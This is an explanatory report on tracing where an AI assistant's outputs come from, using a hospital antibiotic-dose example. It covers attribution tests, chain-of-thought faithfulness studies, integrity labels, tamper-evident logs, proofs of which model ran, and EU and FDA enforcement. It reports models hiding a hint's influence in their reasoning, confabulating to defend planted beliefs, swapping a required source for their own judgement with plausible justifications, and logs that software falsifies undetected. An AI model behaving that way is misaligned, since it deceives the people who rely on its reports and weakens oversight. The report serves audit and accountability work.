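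Suppose the assistant retrieved both table 2 and yesterday's ward note, which reads "continue 400 mg daily", but cited only the table. The figures in this example are invented.

| Removed from the input | Probability of "400 mg every 24 hours" | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | – |
| Table 2 (cited) | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Ward note (not cited) | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Both | 0.05 | 2.89 |

The assistant cited the guideline but was mostly repeating yesterday's dose, which matters a great deal if the patient's kidneys have worsened overnight. The last row shows a weakness of removing one document at a time. Table 2 appears to have almost no effect while the note is present, but it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.30 when the note is removed. The ContextCite method reduces this problem by removing many random combinations of passages and fitting a simple model to the resulting probabilities.

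*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) combines the removal test with a check of the citations. Its system gives each retrieved document one of four verdicts.

| | Removing it changes the output enough | Removing it changes the output too little |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

Faizan and Alharthi ran the system, with a small language model, on 7,405 questions that each require facts from more than one article. The model answered 53.5% correctly, and its citations scored 71.6% for matching the articles that the benchmark lists as supporting evidence. But they switched off the removal test for this run because, with ten documents per question, it would have required about 11 model runs per question. The study therefore has no estimate of how often the cited documents differ from those that influenced the answer.

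The verdicts come from a single question, whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that they did and cited the two right articles. The removal test rated one article as used and the other as a hallucinated citation. It also rated seven of the eight uncited documents as influential.

ProvenAI is a useful design for an audit, but this result offers little evidence about how models behave. The software had no access to token probabilities, so it scored how much the text changed when a document was removed, with a weight of 0.8 on the answer's words and 0.2 on the citations. It normally set the threshold at the median score, which makes about half the documents count as influential regardless of how much they matter. The average score here was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so even the "hallucinated" citation must have scored at least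 about 0.65. Removing that article changed much of the text, though less than removing most of the others did. The method can also miss a document's influence, because removing the document can lower the probability of the most likely token from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing a word.

A hospital could use the removal test to investigate a disputed dose if it had stored the full input and could still run the same model version. The test would be unnecessary in many disputes. If table 2 plainly supports the dose, the doctor can rely on the table whether or not the assistant used it.

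### Does written reasoning reveal what influenced the answer?

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is a better candidate for provenance than an explanation requested afterwards, because the model generates it before the answer and uses it as input. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when the prompt also affects the answer in ways the steps leave out.

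To test for shortcuts, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not reliably higher for larger models.

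The rise since 2025 is not clear evidence of progress. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, went from 39% to 74.8%, but Young suggests that more explicit hints, looser judging and possible updates to the model account for the difference. The measured rate also depends heavily on the judging method. A second method, which counted any matching keyword as an acknowledgement, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%.

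Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A hospital that stored only the final answers shown to doctors would lose most of these disclosures.

Whether a model's stated reasoning mentions an influence may also depend on the kind of influence. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Reasoning that doesn't mention yesterday's ward note is therefore poor evidence that the note had no effect.

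Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing the prompt and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. In one example, a model planned a historical timeline from a prompt that described a character called Wilson as not neutral. In 27 of 30 samples, the reasoning did not discuss how to portray Wilson, and in the other three it called him neutral without noting the conflict with the prompt.

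*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment on whether models can report their own instructions. Researchers planted a false topic in models that were writing a haiku. When forced to quote the request word for word, most of the models gave the planted topic in all eight test conditions, and one did so in seven. The four models scored on their poems wrote 95 of 96 haiku about the planted topic. Because the researchers planted the topic deliberately, the results don't give an error rate for normal use. They do show that the same fault can corrupt both an answer and the model's account of the request, but a log of the request would be unaffected.

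Even candid reasoning may mislead a reader who cannot see the instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines cases where models depart from a source they were supposed to report faithfully. Of the reasoning it collected from Claude Sonnet on such sources, 65.1% justified the departure, for example by arguing that the source was misinformation. This looks responsible to a reader who doesn't know that the task was to report what the source said. A dosing assistant could similarly replace the hospital's guideline with one it judged better and give a sensible reason.

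Written reasoning is still worth reading. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that it tends to be faithful when the model needs the steps to get the answer right, as it might for a long dose calculation, but that models can also keep writing steps long after reaching an answer. Either way, the doctor can check "5 mg × 80 kg = 400 mg" against the guideline and the patient's weight without knowing whether that line caused the output.

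### Can attribution methods fill the gap?

Feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input value contributed to a model's prediction. They work better on models with a fixed set of inputs than on chatbots. SHAP averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. For example, a program might predict a 10% risk of hearing damage for an average patient, 20% given this patient's kidney function alone, 14% given the dose alone, and 30% given both. Kidney function adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it 13. The dose gets 7, and together they account for the rise from 10% to 30%. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, records the program's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results that holds only for patients with similar data.

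These methods can show that a prediction depended heavily on kidney function, which is the kind of information called for in the explainability section of the draft Annex 22. But they don't check where the inputs came from. SHAP would assign the same 13 points to the kidney result whether it came from this morning's blood sample or from another patient's file.

Training data attribution looks for the training documents that led a model to give an answer. The direct test is to remove a document, train the model again and compare the answers, but repeating this for each document would take far too much computation for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, but their accuracy is hard to confirm for large models because checking the estimates requires retraining. A simpler method searches the training data for passages that match the output. Outsiders can do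 this only when the developer has published the data, as the research institute AI2 has for its OLMo models.

A match in the training data shows that the model could have learned a sentence from a particular document, which is useful for long or unusual passages. It is of little use for "400 mg every 24 hours", which may appear in thousands of documents. The search also would not rule out that the dose came from the patient's file.

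### What can count as provenance?

Only records that the surrounding system makes while it runs can count as provenance on their own.

| Evidence | What it can establish about the 400 mg | Status |
|---|---|---|
| System log of the input | Which guideline text and kidney test the model received | Provenance |
| Generated citation | Where the doctor can look to check the dose | Evidence to check |
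| Removal test | Whether the dose depends on a document in a rerun | Evidence about influence |
| Written reasoning | Which steps and factors may have played a part | Evidence to check |
| SHAP or LIME | Which input values moved a prediction | Evidence about influence |
| Training data match | That similar text was available in training | Weak evidence |

System logs are stronger evidence because they do not depend on the model's account. The retrieval program can record the identifier of each passage it fetches before the model generates any text. If the model then cites a table it never received, an investigator can find the error by checking the log. Logs can be incomplete or altered, but an investigator can check them against the guideline archive, the laboratory's records and the vendor's files.

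A log shows only what the model received, so a hospital should not record a dose as "based on table 2" just because the assistant retrieved that table. The doctor still has to confirm that the table supports the dose. If the log shows that the model received no guideline, a citation to table 2 cannot establish where the dose came from, even if the citation is correct.

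## How can software enforce a provenance requirement?

Software can enforce a provenance requirement by keeping untraceable output out of the fields and machines that carry out a decision. A hospital's ordering system, for example, could show a doctor a proposed dose of 400 mg but refuse to put it into an order until the doctor had confirmed it from another source. This check relies on provenance records, so the hospital also needs evidence that nobody has altered them and that the model they name is the one that ran. Cryptography can verify that the records are unaltered with little computation, but verifying which model ran still takes a lot. It cannot show that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every event.

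### Labels and the gate

In 1977 Kenneth Biba, of the American research organisation MITRE, published rules for military computers that stop unreliable data from corrupting important data. Every program and every piece of data has an integrity label, such as "low" or "high". Under Biba's low-water-mark rule, a program that reads data with a lower label than its own drops to that label, and from then on it can change only data at that level or below. Whatever it produces can therefore have a label no higher than the lowest among its inputs:

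*L*(output) = min(*L*(input 1), …, *L*(input *n*)).

Biba proved that this also holds along a chain of programs. Data cannot reach a place with a higher label than its source, however often programs copy, combine and rewrite it. Microsoft later used a related scheme in Windows Vista, running Internet Explorer at a low level so that a hijacked browser could not alter system files.

The hospital needs only two labels, "traceable" and, below it, "advisory". An input is traceable if its provenance record is complete. Software can check part of that record by looking up the guideline's identifier in the hospital's archive and the kidney test's identifier in the laboratory's system. Suppose the assistant read the current guideline, this morning's kidney test and a ward note that somebody pasted from a chatbot without keeping a record. The note is advisory, so the proposed 400 mg dose is advisory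 too, even if the assistant logged its run perfectly. The dose would also be advisory if every input were traceable but the log of the run lacked the model version.

The gate could then work as follows:

1. The assistant sends the ordering system the dose together with its provenance record.
2. The ordering system works out the label from the record. A traceable dose can fill the order field, where the doctor reviews it. An advisory dose appears in a separate panel, and the software rejects any attempt to write it into the order or send it to the infusion pump.
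3. To order the drug anyway, the doctor opens the guideline in the archive and the kidney test in the laboratory's system, works out the dose and enters it along with both sources.
4. The ordering system records the doctor's name. The order now rests on the doctor's calculation, not on the assistant's output.

Under Biba's rule labels can only fall, so the third step is a deliberate exception and the weakest point of the design. The confirmation should apply to one exact order, including the patient, drug, amount and interval, and a program other than the assistant should record it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates why with an invented firm that promises a person approves every external email. The firm's AI agent sends an attachment to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the firm's authorisation server, a separate system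 that issues permissions, holds no approval for that recipient and file. Zhao counts this as a breach of the firm's policy. The click shows only that the agent's interface logged a confirmation under somebody's account. An approval on the separate server would be better evidence, though it would not show what the person understood either.

The ordering system also needs to receive the evidence itself. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) tested a series of safety checks around a small language model, the last of which decided whether to release an answer. The last check's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5% when it did not receive the evidence that earlier steps had gathered. The study tested whether answers were fit to release, not whether anyone could trace them, but an ordering system that received only "400 mg" and the word "traceable" would also lack the evidence to check that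 claim.

### Where the labels leak

Biba's proof covers only data that moves through software that enforces the labels. If a doctor reads "400 mg" in the advisory panel and types it into the order field, the ordering system will treat it as a number from an authorised doctor. Similarly, if the doctor pastes the dose into a ward note, the next day the assistant will treat the note as the doctor's own opinion, and the dose will count as traceable although no one has checked it.

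The hospital can narrow these gaps by having its record system keep the label on text that staff copy between notes. The ordering system could also compare each typed dose with recent advisory outputs and prompt for a source when they match. Some of these prompts would be needless interruptions, because a doctor and the assistant will often reach the same dose independently. The comparison would also miss a dose that one doctor reads to another over the phone.

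Routine sign-off is harder to prevent. A doctor can open the guideline, close it at once and enter 400 mg, and automation bias makes this more likely when the dose looks plausible. The log would still show that a named person opened the right documents in the right order. A short time between opening the guideline and confirming the dose may mean that the doctor didn't read it, but it may also mean that the doctor knows the table well.

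A strict gate can make this worse by stopping too many orders. Biba warned that, because labels only fall, careless use could leave everything with the lowest label. Suppose each output draws on ten documents, and 5% of the hospital's documents are advisory. If a document's chance of being used doesn't depend on its label, about 40% of outputs (1 − 0.95¹⁰) become advisory. That share rises as those outputs enter new notes. Doctors who have to confirm nearly half of all doses will probably learn to confirm them without looking. The hospital can slow the spread by starting each request afresh, so that one advisory note doesn't affect later answers, and by leaving advisory notes out of the search when a better source exists.

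Biba also described a version that blocks nothing and only tracks the lowest label among the material behind each item. The hospital could run its gate this way for a month to learn how many orders it would stop and which missing records would cause the stops.

### Making later changes visible

The gate and any later investigation depend on files that somebody with access to the server could change after a patient comes to harm. A hash chain makes such changes visible. The hash of each entry covers the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

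*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th record, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. Suppose entry 5 gives the patient's weight as 80 kg and someone changes it to 64 kg. The entry no longer matches *h*₅. If that person also replaces *h*₅, then *h*₆ is wrong, because the software computed it from the old value. Inserting an entry, swapping two or deleting one from the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

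*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small open-source library that keeps such a chain for AI-assisted work. Each entry also links to the earlier entries it depends on, so a reviewer can start from a conclusion and retrieve the evidence for it. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 randomised trials, and the library detected the change every time. This result is expected from the mathematics, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works. The speed measurements are more useful. Recording an entry took about 22 microseconds, and verifying a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds.

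An insider who controls the storage can use the same speed to change entry 5 and recompute every later hash, which would take about four seconds for 100,000 entries at the rate Nakrani measured. The rebuilt chain is consistent, so the hospital can expose the change only if it has lodged its latest hash with an outsider beforehand. That hash is a few dozen characters long and depends on every earlier entry, but it doesn't disclose any patient's data. If the hospital later presents a rebuilt chain, its hash at the same entry will differ from the one the outsider holds.

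Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured how much each layer of protection adds. They tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic entries at ten positions, including the last, and checked whether verification detected the changes. The middle column adds a Merkle tree, which summarises a batch of entries in a single hash. The last column adds a copy of that hash on a public blockchain.

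| Change to the log | Hash chain alone | With Merkle tree | With outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later hash covers it. It also cannot reveal that a hospital has shown one history to a regulator and another to a patient's lawyer, because each history is internally consistent. The 100% figures in the middle column assume that the intruder does not also rebuild the tree. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, points out that only an outside copy can expose a rewrite of the entire log.

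The full system added about 48 microseconds to a typical entry. At the paper's projected prices, lodging a hash for every 100 entries cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap secondary blockchain, against $6,885 on the main Ethereum chain. If each of the hospital's 200 daily outputs produced 11 entries, the cheaper option would cost about five cents a day. However, 100 entries would take about an hour to accumulate, and an intruder could rewrite any entries made since the last hash was lodged. A hospital with such a small log should lodge hashes at fixed times instead.

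It probably doesn't need a blockchain either. Bindschaedler and colleagues find blockchains most useful when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance whom to trust. A hospital and its vendor can agree on that in their contract.

Besides improving security, structured entries make logs easier to search. In one simulated incident, a plain text search for safety checks in an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A query on a dedicated field returned only that one. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves in these tests, so a real investigation would give less clear-cut results.

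### Merkle trees, signatures and timestamps

In a simple chain, an outside auditor who wants to check one dose against the lodged hash would need every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight records, the auditor can check the third using only the hash of the fourth, the combined hash of the first two and the combined hash of the last four. The auditor recomputes the root from the third record and these hashes, then compares it with the lodged root.

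Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this proof. A million records need about 20 hashes (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. At 2,200 entries a day, the hospital would reach a million in about 15 months. It could then give a patient's lawyer that patient's entries and prove that they belong to the log, while keeping the others private. *Right to History* (2026) notes that public logs of website security certificates already use the same structure to protect billions of certificates. These logs also provide proofs that today's version extends yesterday's, so an auditor can confirm that the operator has only added entries.

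A digital signature shows who vouches for a record. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signature protects the hospital against forgery by anyone who lacks the private key. But if that key is on the same server as the log, an intruder who takes over the server can alter the log and sign it again.

A signature does not establish when somebody signed, because the computer's clock can be wrong or deliberately reset. For a trusted timestamp, the hospital sends a hash to an independent authority, which adds the time and signs the two together, so the hash must have existed by then. A record that the vendor invented three weeks after an injury could not carry a timestamp from the day of the dose, although a record invented a minute before the authority stamped it would look genuine. *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking an agent's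 actions against signed permissions, notes that EU law presumes that data with a timestamp from a qualified provider has not been changed since it was stamped. This presumption does not cover whether the data was true.

A hospital that erases personal data and keeps only the hashes can still verify its log. The system that *aiAuthZ* describes also records each erasure as a new entry, so anyone can see when the hospital deleted something, but not what it deleted.

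### Content credentials

C2PA, the standard for signed statements about a file's origin and edits, applies the same tools to individual files. The set of statements, called a content credential, includes a hash of the content. A viewer can use the signature to check that a known organisation signed the statements, and the hash to check that nobody has changed the file since.

If the assistant exported a treatment plan as a PDF, a credential could prove that the plan came from the vendor's software and that nobody had later altered it, for example by changing 400 mg to 40 mg. It would not prove that the statements were true when the vendor signed them, or that 400 mg was the right dose. The standard allows extra statements, so a vendor could include the guideline and model version. An ordinary viewer could confirm that the vendor had signed these statements, but not that the model had received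 that guideline.

Many programs also strip credentials when they save or convert a file, so a missing credential does not show that the file is fake or that a person wrote it. When a doctor types a dose into an order field, the database stores a number with no credential attached. C2PA is therefore better suited to the documents that organisations send one another than to the gate inside the hospital.

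### Proving which model ran

A log entry that names a model is only the vendor's claim about which model ran. The vendor might have substituted a cheaper model, or an intruder might have altered the original.

With hardware attestation, a processor computes a hash of the software in a protected part of the machine and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The hospital compares this hash with the approved version's. The hash must also cover the model's parameters, or the vendor could load another model into the approved software. Attestation takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the hospital must trust the chip's design and its keys. An attacker who stole a key could forge attestations for any software.

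An auditor who has the model can instead run the same input again. Rounding can change the answer from one run to the next, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the vendor cheated. One method, TOPLOC, compares compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate values and tolerates small differences, as Solberg explains in *Sable* (2026). The result is a statistical judgement. The auditor also needs a copy of the model, which the vendor of a closed model would share only with an auditor it trusted.

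A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, without requiring the checker to have a copy of the model or trust a chip. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's parameters. For a given prompt and answer, software then expresses every step of the model's calculation as equations and produces a proof that the committed parameters satisfy these equations. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment. It is a zero-knowledge proof if it reveals nothing else about the parameters.

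Two systems released in November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, show the current overhead. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers at two universities and a cryptography company, and Solberg built Sable. The figures for FlashProve come mainly from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
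|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one graphics processor | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Processor time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | About 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |
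| Hides the parameters | Yes | No |

The multiples are large, but a hospital makes few requests. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proving 200 requests a day would cost $12.80 and occupy one graphics processor for about five hours. Each proof takes a minute and a half, which is too long to delay an urgent dose, but the vendor could produce it afterwards for the file.

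A bigger limitation is that the proofs cover a modified version of the model, which uses only whole numbers because both systems require exact arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Its versions of two other models scored within two points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. A hospital would have to test the whole-number version on its own doses, since it would be using that version.

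Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, says that FlashProve by default checks only the single token that follows a stretch of text. A looser optional check covers every token, but neither check covers the random choices most chatbots make when picking tokens. Sable covers the whole reply, including those choices. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they would gradually reveal a closed model's parameters. Solberg estimates that this would take about 20,000 proofs, or 100 days of the hospital's requests. For now, Sable therefore suits models whose parameters are already public.

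*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports a way to prove that a particular model produced a reply. The method works on ordinary, unmodified models and covers the random choices made in generating the reply. In calibration on five models, the checks rejected none of nearly four million correct pieces of computation, which is evidence that honest vendors would pass. The claim that dishonest vendors would fail rests on mathematical arguments, many of which Song has checked by computer.

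Checking a random sample of the calculation takes much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the vendor commit to all the intermediate values of a run and then reveal a few that the checker picks at random. For a model with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an earlier full-proof system needed 388 seconds. But a single check can easily miss a substitution. If each check had a 5% chance of catching one, 60 checks would have about a 95% chance of catching a vendor that always cheated, but a check of one disputed dose would be nearly worthless. Sampling therefore suits a regulator that monitors a vendor over months better than a court that must decide about one patient.

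A regulator could also demand full proofs that a company serves only approved models, a use that ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* mentions. But UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve. Its developers also warn that the paper, the computer-checked protocol and the running code may not match exactly.

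### Events that nobody logged

Methods that protect a log preserve its entries as they were written, whether or not they were accurate. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent whose software kept a hash chain over its own log. They made the software falsify the log as it ran, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

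Records can also have gaps without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used coding tool, accepts one action per turn. When a model proposes several at once, the tool rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections of this and one other kind left gaps in the records of 19 out of 28 runs with one model. Nothing in those records is false, and a reader cannot tell that anything is missing. People also often miss changes to records. Dai and colleagues altered records in one place and showed each record to three people. At least two of the three noticed the change in 37% of the altered records, and at least two wrongly suspected 10% of the untouched ones.

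Adding a second log did work. It was kept by separate software that saw everything passing between the agent and the model. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Deployed agents rarely have a second log. In all 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined, only the software that ran the agent wrote the log.

Zhao proves the same conclusion. If the organisation under audit writes all the records and can leave events out, no sound method can confirm a claim such as "a person approved every email", however well the records are signed. Refuting such a claim is easier, because one proven exception is enough. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log lists three emails in a month and the firm's mail server lists four. The auditor can be sure that the fourth email went out, but not that the agent sent it, because the account is shared.

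The hospital already has possible sources for a second log. The laboratory's system can record each request for a kidney test, the model's developer can record each call it bills for, and the pharmacy records each order. If a call appears in the developer's log but not in the assistant's, that suggests the assistant's log left it out. An entry in the assistant's log with no matching call suggests that the entry was fabricated. The ordering system could treat a dose as advisory until the logs agree. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that in future, if every action had to pass through one program, hardware attestation could show that nobody had modified the program to skip the recording.

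A dose can be wrong even when the logs agree. If the weight in the patient's file is wrong, the logs will still match, every signature and proof will verify, and the ordering system will accept the 400 mg dose as traceable. The doctor therefore has to review traceable doses too.

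## How do regulators and courts enforce provenance requirements?

Regulators and courts mostly enforce provenance requirements indirectly, through general rules about who must approve documents, who must hand over evidence and who bears the burden of proof. When FDA reprimanded the drug maker Purolea over its AI agents, it relied on a duty to review documents rather than a duty to keep logs. The EU AI Act's large fines for failing to keep logs do not apply yet. A new EU liability law may do more for record-keeping, because it lets courts count a withheld record against the company.

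### Inspection: the Purolea case

FDA investigators visited Purolea's factory in Livonia, Michigan, from 28 to 30 October 2025. The firm, which made homeopathic drugs, told them that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records, which set out how staff make and check each batch. The investigators also found that Purolea had sold its drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably makes a good product. The firm replied that it had not known the law required this, because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

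In its letter of 2 April 2026, FDA cited Purolea's failure to review AI-generated documents as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c). The regulation makes a drug maker's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications, and does not mention AI. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

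This remedy limits all AI output to advice, even if its origin can be traced. The letter includes no questions about which model wrote the documents or what instructions it received. It cites the firm's own statement as evidence that AI was used. A less candid firm could have filed the same documents under an employee's name, and an inspector without provenance records would have struggled to detect the AI use.

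The required review might also have missed the most serious AI-related failure, which was the agent's omission of a legal requirement. A reviewer who checks only the existing documents will not notice that one is missing, so the reviewer has to know independently what the law requires.

Purolea stopped making drugs, but that can't be attributed to the AI finding. The plant had many other problems, which would have given FDA ample grounds for a letter even if Purolea had never used AI. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas. The firm had released products without testing them for harmful microbes, had not adequately tested its ingredients, and had accepted its suppliers' test certificates without checking that they were reliable. It also sold unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes.

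In the letter, FDA gave the firm 15 working days to reply and imposed no fine. It asked how the firm would verify the products still on sale and warned that it might seize goods or seek an injunction. It also advised the firm to have a qualified consultant audit the whole operation before trying to restore its standing with the agency.

The trade site ECA's *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* treats the case as the agency's first warning letter relating to AI. A lawyer interviewed in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) did not take the letter as a sign that FDA opposes AI. The letter's wording supports that reading, since FDA accepts AI as an aid in writing documents.

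### Fines under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, companies that breach their logging duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, while a small vendor with a turnover of €10 million could face at most €300,000. Each country decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a public hospital or police force may face no fine.

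The main duties relevant to records and labels come into force at different times, according to the amended text that Osborne Clarke published.

| Who can be fined | For what | From |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI models | Missing documentation, or failing to answer the European Commission's requests properly | 2 August 2026 |
| Companies that provide or use chatbots and content generators | Failing to disclose or mark AI content | 2 August 2026, with four more months to add machine-readable marks for generators already on the market |
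| Providers and deployers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as police face searches | Failing to keep logs | 2 December 2027 |
| Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Failing to keep logs | 2 August 2028 |

For now, no authority can use the act to fine the hospital or its vendor for failing to log the origin of a 400 mg dose. Authorities can fine the developer of the underlying model, but for different failures. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) quotes the Commission's summary of the developer's duties, which include documenting certain information and giving it to authorities or to companies that build on the model. That information describes the model in general, so it would not show which guideline the assistant retrieved for one patient.

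These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine only a year later (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives 24 August. Some requests concerned safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk 2026). Published accounts up to early December report no fines.

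In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that orders to correct a fault will outnumber large fines in the first year. He argues that an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a single fine. Such an order would suit a provenance failure because it would last only as long as the records were missing. Soares reports that civil society groups told the Commission before August that the regime would lose credibility if it never used its penalties.

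The act also sets a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for companies that give a national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. A vendor could be fined under this rule for handing over a doctored log, but not for truthfully replying that it had no log. Not having a log could still lead to the larger fine once the logging duties apply.

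### Disclosure and the presumption of defect

Suppose the doctor in the dose example had not noticed that the file listed the patient's weight as 80 kg when it was really 64 kg, and that the resulting dose of 400 mg instead of 320 mg had damaged the patient's hearing. A fine would not compensate the patient, and the evidence needed to win damages would mostly be on the vendor's servers.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products first sold or used in the EU after 8 December 2026. An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

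Article 9 helps the patient get evidence from the vendor. The patient must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the order for 400 mg, the true weight and the guideline's 5 mg per kilogram. The court must then require the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. It can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an easily understandable form instead of as a large raw log.

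Under Article 10, if the vendor fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect, as hearing loss would be for an overdose of this antibiotic. The vendor may rebut both presumptions, but that would be difficult without the log.

| What the vendor does | Likely consequence |
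|---|---|
| Produces a log in which the assistant read 80 kg and applied the guideline correctly | The vendor can argue that the hospital's data was at fault, though the patient may reply that a safe assistant would have questioned a weight nearly two months old |
| Produces a log in which the assistant misapplied the guideline | The patient has strong evidence of a defect |
| Has a log but withholds it | The court presumes a defect |
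| Has no log | The court presumes a defect or its causal role only if the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving it and shows that it is likely |

As the first row shows, keeping records can help the vendor, because a log can clear it or show that the model's developer caused the defect and should reimburse the vendor. If the assistant was defective, Article 13 does not let the vendor pay the patient less because someone else, such as the doctor, also made a mistake, and Article 15 rules out a contract term that limits the vendor's liability to the patient. The notice "for decision support only" could still matter when the court decides whether the assistant was defective, because the court considers how the manufacturer presented the product.

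The directive also gives companies a reason to keep logs for longer than the AI Act's minimum of six months. A patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The outer limit is normally ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Matheson, advises makers of medicines and medical devices to check that they preserve key safety evidence and can retrieve it.

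Lawyers who defend companies are more critical. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, warns that the presumptions might in practice erode the rule that claimants must prove their case. But a company can avoid the presumption for non-disclosure by disclosing the evidence it has, and the patient must make a plausible case before the court orders any disclosure.

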